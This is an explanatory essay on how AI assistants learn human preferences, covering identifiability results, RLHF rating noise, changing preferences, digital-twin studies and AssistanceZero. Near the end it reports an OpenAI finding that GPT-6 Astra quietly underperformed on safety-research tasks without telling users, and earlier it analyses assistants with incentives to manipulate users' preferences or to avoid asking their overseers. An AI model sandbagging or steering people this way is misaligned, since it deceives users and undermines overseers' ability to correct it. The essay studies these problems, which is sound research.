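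*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a hopeful case and a pessimistic one. In the hopeful case, a few labelled examples would give an assistant a rough idea of what a bias is, which it could then refine by reading psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels as information about people. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. For instance, the effect of the social security numbers works much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The assistant's categories would then match human ones on the labelled examples but differ from them elsewhere. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't fix an image classifier that had learned from the wrong labels.

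Children learn to read other people's motives without a list of every bias, which favours the hopeful case for everyday matters. That case is less convincing where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An assistant that had mastered human judgement would inherit such disagreements, including those about how much risk a retired person should take with her savings.

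### What speech adds

The assistant could ask the teacher whether she lets her grandson win. If the boy is in the room, she will probably deny it whether or not it is true. In private she has less reason to mislead, but the assistant still has to assume that she is honest with it and understands her own motives. These are assumptions about her planner, because speech is also behaviour. Without them, as Armstrong puts it, an assistant that reads a paper on human psychology learns only that somebody wrote it.

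Speech still helps a great deal. If the assistant can assume that its user is usually truthful in private, thousands of her remarks become evidence about her preferences. Speech can also expose biases that actions hide. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone spends freely but wishes they saved more, the spending and the wish reflect different mixtures of preference and bias, and the difference gives some evidence about which is which. The assistant would still need some labels, but perhaps fewer.

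Looking inside the person's head leads to the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She might want his money, or she might be in love with him, believe from his confidence that his cards are even better, and hope to flatter him by losing. Her thought process would reveal which, since she calculates the odds from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But because the parts of a brain aren't labelled, someone reading that process must first know which parts of it represent cards, Bob and winning.

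### Comparisons and language models

Chatbot developers mostly rely on a very restricted form of speech, in which raters choose the better of two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, assuming the model of how raters choose is correct, these choices reveal only differences between rewards, so developers must set the zero point themselves. This causes no problem unless the comparisons fall into separate groups. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores are comparable only between items that similar training comparisons connect. If raters compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, adding 100 to every poem's score fits the data equally well, so the reward model has no basis for ranking a good poem against a good recipe.

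The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, can also be too simple for the data. It applies the noisily rational formula to two options. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when the model can represent the pattern in a set of comparisons. It can't if, for example, most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when anonymous raters split evenly between two responses, no quantity of their answers can distinguish three possible explanations. The raters might all be choosing more or less at random, half might firmly prefer each response, or all of them might have wanted to choose neither and picked one because the form required it. Each case calls for a different reaction. A developer might average out random noise, build different versions for people who firmly disagree,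 and ask a better question if nobody wanted to choose.

Two changes to the form solve the problem within their model. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement, because firmly divided raters contradict each other half the time but each repeats their own answer. Allowing raters to decline reveals how many would prefer not to choose. The first change assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, so it would mislead if raters remembered their first answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a reward model that estimates both the average reward of a response and how much that reward varies. Comparisons alone can't identify both quantities, but data on how often the response clears each of two fixed standards make them identifiable.

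Better questions can therefore remove a lot of ambiguity, but they rely on an assumption about how answers relate to preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot establish this relationship.

### Predicting behaviour and knowing preferences

Economists have long separated summarising what people do from inferring what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts the models used for each. Models that summarise behaviour correspond to imitation in machine learning and need no assumption that people are rational. Models that infer preferences do need one, but they let researchers judge whether a change would make people better off and predict how people would respond to something unprecedented.

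Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, leaving little past variation from which to predict the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred drivers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced emissions. Rawat and Rust also describe a system for Google Maps that inferred what travellers value in a route from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Ordinary assumptions about rationality seem to work well enough for choosing a route, which people have a lot of practice at and mostly want similar things from.

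With enough data and a suitable model, continued learning can make an assistant's predictions of behaviour as good as the randomness in that behaviour allows. It improves the assistant's knowledge of preferences only as far as the assistant's assumptions about how people turn preferences into actions are correct. Suppose an assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a chess teacher wants to win and chooses moves that serve that goal, rather than wanting to lose and choosing moves that work against that goal. The odds will be the same after a million games, because both explanations predict the same moves. If the assistant's designers ruled out the second explanation from the start, it will be certain that the teacher wants to win, but because of their assumption rather than the games.

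The same applies to her savings. After twelve years, the assistant may be able to predict that she will tell it to stop moving the money, and even the words she will use. To tell whether she says this because she prefers the old fund or because she is mistaken about the new one, it also needs an assumption about how she makes such decisions, which more years of correct predictions would not provide.

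## Whether people have fixed and complete preferences to learn

The results so far concern whether the assistant can find the teacher's utility function, but many psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have one. If her ranking has gaps, or parts of it last only a month, an assistant could learn everything about her and still not know what she would want it to do. This also affects deference, because Russell's assistant defers on the grounds that she knows something it does not.

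### Preferences people form when asked

People often work out a preference only when asked, and the wording of the question can affect the result. For example, they choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive a treatment than when told that 10% die. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for similar effects in ratings from two datasets of human feedback on AI. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness in one wording and 0 in another. When a rater scored two requests with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, although this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

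One reply is that a utility function can accommodate these inconsistencies. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, much as the noisily rational formula implies. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this where people weigh real considerations differently from day to day, but not where people have no view and answer only because the form requires it, or where answers follow the wording. The inconsistencies also didn't average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

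Suppose the teacher would accept the new fund if told it had a nine in ten chance of success, but refuse it if told it had a one in ten chance of failure. An assistant that knows this can predict both answers, so it decides which one she gives when it chooses the wording. Even if the assistant then defers to her answer, she has very little control.

### How often people repeat their answers

Researchers can measure how stable preferences are by asking people the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

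Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, in six different scenarios, and repeated the questions about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Earlier studies of other moral questionnaires found correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, so these ratings do not seem unusually unstable.

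Everyday judgements can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

This inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict a single answer. In the kidney study, a predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would be right 80–94% of the time. The 68% in the chatbot study is how often two answers matched, and because both may vary, a perfect predictor could be right more often than that. Suppose people choose their favourite reply with probability p each time, independently. Their two answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 0.8,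 so a perfect predictor would be right 80% of the time. If instead 36% of the choices were completely fixed and the rest were coin flips, the answers would also match 68% of the time, but a perfect predictor would be right only 68% of the time.

People sometimes change their answers by mistake and sometimes because they have changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. These participants may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone could not show which. An assistant should ignore the mistakes and follow the changes of mind. If it treats every change as a mistake, it can become certain of the teacher's preferences while still failing to predict a fifth of her answers, and it will have less and less reason to listen to any single answer.

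### Options a person cannot rank

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions include completeness, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe someone choosing between a democracy where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps.

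Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from indifference. Suppose the teacher can't decide whether to stay near her friends or move near her grandchildren. If she were indifferent, taking £500 off the cost of moving would make her prefer to move. If she still can't decide, no utility function fits her preferences, because a utility function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

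An assistant that assumes she has a utility function will probably misread her wavering. Under the noisily rational formula, wavering is a sign that two options are nearly equal in value, so the assistant would gain little by asking which she prefers. It may therefore make the choice for her, even though this is one of the decisions she most wants to make herself.

Designers could instead represent her preferences with a set of utility functions, some giving more weight to friends and others to family. The assistant would treat an option as better only if every function in the set ranked it higher. All of them would rank the cheaper of two equally good removal firms higher, but some would rank moving above staying and others would do the reverse. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that this only postpones the problem, because when the assistant has to act, it must still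 weigh the values, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which is impractical on a large scale. The objection is strong for a system that moderates millions of posts, but weaker for the teacher's assistant, because the teacher rarely faces a choice like this and can make it herself.

Spizzirri also argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of doubt, because all its candidates are utility functions. If none is correct, the assistant may still become confident in one of them. The argument relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's influential but disputed view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

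Adding partial rankings to the list of candidates would let the assistant conclude that the teacher has no preference between the two homes. It would still need a rule for what to do next, because both players in an assistance game are meant to maximise a reward, and here there isn't one. The possibility that she knows better would no longer be a reason to let her choose, since there is no ranking for her to know. The assistant would need a different reason to let her choose, such as that where she lives is up to her.

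### People who are unsure of their own values

Someone who rejects Berlin's view might say that the teacher has a preference about where to live but has not discovered it yet. The assistance game also excludes this possibility, because it assumes that she knows her reward function from the start.

A common reply is that the assistant should aim for her informed preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and thought harder. If she has never lived near her grandchildren, she might find out from a month's visit whether she would like it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, since learning and reflection can explain many apparent changes in preference.

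It works less well for moral questions. Suppose the teacher is unsure whether to leave her grandchildren equal shares or give more to the one who is ill. Further thought might lead her to different answers depending on which arguments she heard first. A rule for choosing between those answers would itself express a value. Spizzirri similarly argues that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values can conflict in the same way.

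Informed preferences are harder to learn than present ones, so they should keep the assistant uncertain for longer. Aiming for them also reduces the authority of what the teacher says now. If she says "stop", that is only evidence of what she would say after reflection, and an assistant confident that she would then want it to continue has a reason to carry on.

### Preferences that change

Even well-informed preferences can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant could know exactly what she wanted on each occasion and still not know which request to follow.

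Carroll and colleagues' formal model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, resembles an assistance game in which only the assistant acts. The main change is that θ now stands for the person's whole state of mind, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and it can change. This alters two parts of the definition:

- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person's state of mind from θ to θ′ when the assistant takes action a;
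- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as a person in state of mind θ would judge it.

Because T depends on a, the assistant can help to change θ.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at +100. He now wants the assistant never to show them, but after seeing them he would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call this situation normatively ambiguous because no policy is best under every set of preferences the person could have.

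They compare eight notions of what an aligned assistant should maximise:

| Notion | Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock them in, or lead to a life the person comes to dislike |
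| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people develop better ones, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the assistant leaves their natural course unchanged | May leave the assistant little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the assistant less capable, and can still reward influence |
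| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide which, and the assistant may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Bob's case shows the problem with real-time reward. The assistant loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so its total is positive from the third step onwards. Initial reward would protect Bob as he is now, but it fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that follows his initial preferences would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

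We can't determine mathematically which notion is right. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers can stay the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the assistant already knows the person's possible preferences and how they change, so more learning would not settle which notion is right.

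If the teacher's preferences change, the assistant has a reason to keep asking what she wants, because last year's answer may be out of date. But when her earlier and later instructions conflict, deferring to her could mean following either one.

### Assistants that influence preferences or answers

Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result about real-time reward, for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the assistant can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change, then changing the person's preferences is the best policy over a long enough period, because the initial loss of reward happens once while the gain continues. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, an assistant that plans over a short period may favor clickbait, which earns reward immediately and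 loses the user's trust only later.

An assistant may also have an incentive to interfere with the answers it learns from. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that is 50% sure it should bake cakes and 50% sure it should kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts as 1 if that is the right thing to do. Without asking, it expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from causing the deaths. It foresees that if it asked, its programmer would say "cake" and it would then bake one cake, worth 1, so it doesn't ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would put considerable effort into getting the answer "cake".

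The agent's mistake is to stay at 50% when it already knows what the answer will be. Armstrong proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics:

E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h)

No action may change the expected probability that a utility function is correct, given any fact. An agent that meets this condition would favour cake as soon as it foresaw that answer, so it would gain nothing by not asking. It can still learn from a question whose answer it can't foresee. The answer may move its belief from 50% to 0% or 100%, but the average of the two is still 50%.

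The condition prevents the agent from benefiting by steering the answers, but it requires that the agent can't change the correct utility function. If "correct" meant whatever the teacher ends up wanting, an agent that could change what she wants would break the condition. Designers would have to define "correct" differently, so they would again have to choose among Carroll and colleagues' eight notions.

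Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its own utility function. When it switches from u to v, the designers add a constant that offsets any expected gain or loss, so the agent has no reason to seek or resist the switch. But the agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and it might not protect the mechanism that updates its values.

An assistant's record of good predictions is harder to interpret when it has influenced the person it predicts. An assistant that has spent twelve years choosing which letters the teacher sees first may predict her well partly because it has shaped her habits. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that we can't tell whether a system respects people's choices or shapes what they want by checking that it satisfies the preferences they express. Spizzirri raises a similar worry about consent, since people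 may approve an action because they have come to trust a system that benefits from their trust. The teacher's approval of the new fund is a weak check on the assistant if it has spent years making her more likely to approve.

### People who disagree

An assistant that serves several people has to combine their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs if three conditions hold. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, everyone involved, including the assistant, must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the people must have the same beliefs, and the assistant must prefer whatever they all prefer. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

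Suppose three of the teacher's grandchildren own a cottage. Selling it is worth 10 to each of the first two and −50 to the third. With equal weights, the total is −30, so the assistant should keep the cottage. If we triple all of the first two grandchildren's numbers, the total becomes 60 − 50 = 10, so it should sell. Tripling them changes nobody's preferences, so the assistant could know all three rankings perfectly and still not know whether to sell.

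A vote would avoid comparing the numbers, but it would leave out how much the third grandchild stands to lose. Training on comparisons from many raters has a similar effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that it amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that adds up each option's positions in people's rankings. They would rather have people agree on standards for what each AI system should do, as families do when they appoint an executor and set out the executor's duties. Any such standard has to specify whose instructions count when people disagree, because learning more about each person won't settle that question.

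### Acting well on partial preferences

People help each other all the time without a complete theory of what anyone wants. This makes Carroll and colleagues cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could also make acceptable trade-offs, even if no definition of the best one exists. Many of an assistant's tasks are also easier than the cases above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward function is often good enough for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality or comfort.

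For assistants with a wider role, they propose training to a shared standard of good assistance rather than to one person's preferences. A good assistant would admit what it doesn't know. It would help people understand their options in hard choices, then leave the decision to them. It would let people's values develop without manipulation, and it would refuse to harm others. It would still learn what its user likes, but it would follow the standard in using that knowledge.

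Spizzirri objects that any fixed standard goes out of date as AI changes the world around it, and that regular retraining only replaces one fixed standard with another. Spizzirri instead favours a system whose values keep developing through its interactions with people, though whether anyone can build one is an open question. Such a system would also need protection against the kinds of influence Carroll and colleagues describe, because it would help shape the people it learned from.

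For the teacher, partial preferences are probably enough. She has clear preferences about paying her bills on time and about train journeys, and the assistant can act on those. She may have no settled view about the risk of a fund she first heard of this week. By Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard, the assistant should explain the fund and leave the decision to her, even if the assistant is certain what she will choose.

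## How well present AI systems predict what people want

Researchers have tested how well language models predict the answers of real people. Usually they give a model a record of what one person has said about themselves, then have it answer new questions as that person would. This simulation is called a digital twin. These tests measure how well models predict what people say and do, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that predicting this is not the same as knowing what people prefer.

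### Simulating particular people

The best-known study of this kind is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were. A 2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, for the simulations:

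| Measure | Model knows demographics only | Model has interview and survey answers | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions, exact matches | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games, average error (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Predicting the sample's most common answer to every survey question would have scored 59.3%. A model given only facts such as someone's age, race and politics did hardly better, while the interviews and surveys added 12 points.

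The interviews did not improve predictions in the games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The teacher's decision about her savings is more like these games than like a survey.

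Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on a harder task in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. Earlier twins based on it had reached 71.7% accuracy on questions they had not seen. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) estimates that this is about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

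Each prediction's score depended on its distance from the person's answer. Predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a seven-point scale, for example, scored 0.833. The twins, which had each person's 500 answers, averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers helped the model more in ranking people against each other, but the average correlation between twins and people was still weak, at 0.20 compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

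Peng and colleagues illustrate how a model can rank people better without predicting their answers better. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, which is one point off for each. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each.

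The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were also too rational and too well informed. In a new experiment, they did not reproduce people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, but they showed it strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the model had learned about that experiment in training. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, likewise found that low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual, and that many models stayed close to what is typical of the population.

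Park and colleagues' fuller simulations did better on this point, matching the person's survey answers 73% of the time and the answers of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. The newer model may have helped. It may also have helped that the interviews directly contained the answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring about four tenths. An assistant that has watched someone make many similar decisions is in a comparable position. For a decision about a kind of fund the teacher has never considered, Peng and colleagues' results are probably a better guide.

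### More data, larger models and the ceiling

More information about a person improves predictions, but each addition helps less. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Kinzinger and Hartmann (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026) found a similar pattern with 500 members of a German household panel and 183 questions withheld from the models. They ranked survey items by how much information each carried and added them in stages. Most of the improvement came from the top three quarters of the items, although using all of them gave the best results. The highest accuracy was 78.8%, by the distance-based measure Peng and colleagues used, and the highest correlation was 0.59.

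The evidence on whether larger or newer models predict people better is mixed. Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none produced a higher correlation than GPT-4.1 at its best setting. This may be partly because, after initial training, developers train chatbots to be helpful and correct, which people often are not. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Binz and colleagues showing that this further training makes models from several families worse at matching human behaviour.

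Training on the right kind of data can help more than using a stronger model. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with freely available weights, on other participants' answers to the questions it would have to predict. It reached 75.2% when it also had each person's interview and survey answers, and 62.2% when it had their demographics instead. The reward models behind chatbots also learn from other people's answers. If rating replies is at all like answering a survey, a reward model trained on pooled ratings will miss much of what distinguishes one user from another, and a personalised one will need detailed information about each user.

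It is tempting to conclude from the 72.8% and 79.5% in the table that the simulations are close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. But both figures include all the questions that anyone could get right by guessing the most common answer. Correlations give a better idea of how much room is left. On survey questions with ordered answers, participants' two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76. If the inconsistency is random, a simulation that knew everyone's stable views perfectly would have a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with a single set of answers. The actual figure was 0.64. Park and colleagues corrected for inconsistency by dividing by the square root of each side's reliability:

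corrected correlation = 0.64 / √(0.76 × simulation's reliability) = 0.74

Perfect knowledge of people's stable views would give a correlation of 1. Squaring 0.74 gives 0.55, so the simulations captured a little over half of the stable variation between people. Most of the room for improvement on these questions therefore comes from the model or the information it had, rather than from people changing their answers.

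A system can also leave uncertain cases to the person. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that answered survey questions for crowd workers only when it gave its chosen answer a probability above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions and passed the rest to the worker. Its answers still differed from the worker's own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That may be acceptable in a survey, but one point could separate mild approval of an investment from indifference to it.

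### AssistanceZero

Unlike a digital twin, which only has to predict answers, an assistant must also do something useful with its predictions. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that does this in Minecraft. The player and assistant build inside a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both gain a point when either brings the building one block closer to the player's plan, and both lose a point when either moves it one block further away. The houses used in the tests were not used in training.

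Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. The assistant did almost nothing. Its reward also depended on what the player did, and even a sensible guess about the house often lost a point, so early training mainly taught it not to build. After several adjustments, it still built only about 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded it only for its own actions, which Laidlaw and colleagues warn could be dangerous. An assistant trained that way might gain by preventing the person from acting, so that it could do the work itself.

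Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play Go and chess better than any human. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the player's probable next action;
- promising actions for the assistant;
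- the total reward to expect from this point on.

A search then simulates the results of different actions, using the predicted house to estimate rewards and the predicted player moves to estimate how the player would respond. After each batch of games, training moves the first two outputs towards the actual plan and the player's actual moves, the third towards the actions the search favoured, and the fourth towards the reward that followed. Because the network predicts each location separately, it does not have to list the 10^400 possible houses. The trained assistant built 27% of the house and did just as well without the search, which suggests that the network had already learned most of what the search could add.

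The assistant also needed a realistic partner to train with. Simulated players that maximised reward were far too efficient, and one finished 79% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Players that imitated recordings of people predicted individual moves better but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning produced a player that resembled people in both its moves and its speed, using recordings of only 18 games by five people.

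Laidlaw and colleagues compared the result with two assistants trained in more familiar ways. One learned to predict a builder's next action, much as code-completion tools do, and the other was then trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. Each built less than 3% of the house. They reduced the simulated player's building actions from 245 to about 240, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for an expert human.

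The comparison did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a rater would find it hard to judge a single step, such as moving left rather than up. It therefore doesn't show whether assistance games would do better than the full method used for chatbots. The training program also had the correct plan for every house and could check the network's predictions against it, an advantage that an assistant for the teacher would lack. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose using written task descriptions as the goals, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. The assistant would then learn about what the descriptions and the judge cover, which may leave out things the user cares about.

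### Knowing and caring

Even the weaker results above would have seemed remarkable to many AI safety researchers ten years earlier, and some people think these results should change those researchers' minds. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued this in 2023 in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which is aimed at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI had warned about the dangers of advanced AI since long before chatbots.

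MIRI had described the problem of value identification, which is to produce a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones roughly as people would. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a genie that gets someone's mother out of a building by throwing her out. The wisher hadn't specified that she should be unhurt, and a complete list of such conditions would be very long. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, usually follows the intended meaning of an instruction and gives reasonable answers to moral questions. People can ask it whether an outcome is good, so its knowledge is available to them. Barnett concludes that value identification is easier than MIRI had suggested.

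In Barnett's summary of the reply, MIRI's main worry was that an AI would understand human values and not care about them, never that it would fail to understand them. Soares described most of the problem as "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and choosing the target as a much smaller part. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares an AI to people who know perfectly well that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but still use contraception. One reason to expect knowledge to come more easily than motivation is that mistaken beliefs about people lead to wrong predictions, which training can correct, while a mistaken goal may go uncorrected as long as it produces the right behaviour.

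Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may not care about human values and says that MIRI never expected AI to be unable to understand them. The remaining disagreement is partly about what MIRI claimed. Barnett's quotations support the view that it expected both specifying values and making an AI pursue them to be difficult, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to understand language this well so early. The disagreement is also partly about what "human values" means. If human values are what people would want after learning more and reflecting, a model could give ordinary, sensible answers that are still far from those values. Barnett replies that Yudkowsky's essay was about the judgements people would actually make, and that GPT-4 only needs to be about as good as a human at making them.

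The digital twin studies fit Barnett's claim about people in general better than they fit the idea of an assistant that knows a particular person. Peng and colleagues' model did nearly as well without any information about the individual as with 500 of their answers. The teacher could probably learn from it that most retired people should avoid large risks with their savings, but that is common knowledge and would not resolve her disagreement with an assistant that treats her as an exception.

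### Uncertainty inside a trained network

Even a model that is well informed and motivated to help might not have the uncertainty about what people want that assistance games rely on. Rohin Shah considers assistance games a very good framework but gives this as his main reason for not working on them. If people built advanced AI from explicit planning and search, they could write the uncertainty into the program. Deep learning instead searches through possible programs for one that performs well on the training examples. That program would itself have to keep track of what people might want and narrow down the possibilities as it observes them. Training doesn't guarantee this, because many different programs behave identically on the examples.

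Suppose that, in training, two chatbots both ask the user a question whenever a request is ambiguous. The first asks because it has several hypotheses about what the user wants. The second asks because it has learned that raters give high marks to questions after certain kinds of sentence. Developers who looked only at behaviour in training could not tell them apart. But if a user gave an unusual instruction that didn't resemble those sentences, only the first chatbot would have a reason to check with them.

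AssistanceZero partly avoids this difficulty because its designers can read its estimates about the house directly from one of its outputs. They could build that output because they knew in advance that a goal was an arrangement of blocks. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a person might want. The probabilities a language model gives to its possible answers can't replace such an output. The crowd-work system used these probabilities to decide when to consult the worker, but they only measure uncertainty about which number a worker will choose. A model could be almost certain that the teacher will say "stop" and still have no estimate of whether stopping is good for her.

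### OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's November 2026 report, "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", found that GPT-6 Astra completed less of its coding work when the task was described as safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the report, the code did the same thing in both versions, and researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation. Excluding open refusals reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when the researchers also excluded every attempt in which the model's written reasoning expressed an ethical doubt, however brief.

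The worse work is associated with the doubts, but the doubts may not have caused it, since attempts that raise doubts may differ in other ways. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, rather than a plan to obstruct safety research. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, one of the automated graders used in that training sometimes scored quietly doing less above both refusing openly and doing the whole task. OpenAI could not establish whether that grader was responsible.

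The report shows that a capable model can do less than its users asked without telling them. It reveals little about how well the model had learned their preferences, because OpenAI measured how much work Astra did, not what Astra predicted the researchers would want. Astra may have known that they would prefer an open refusal and still not given one. Or it may have learned from its training that people wanted it to quietly do less. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

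Astra's doubts also differed from the uncertainty in an assistance game. They were about whether a task was ethical, whereas Russell's assistant is unsure what the person wants and can expect to learn something by asking. When OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, the gap between the two kinds of task grew by half.

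## Why uncertainty makes an assistant accept correction, and how learning weakens the reason

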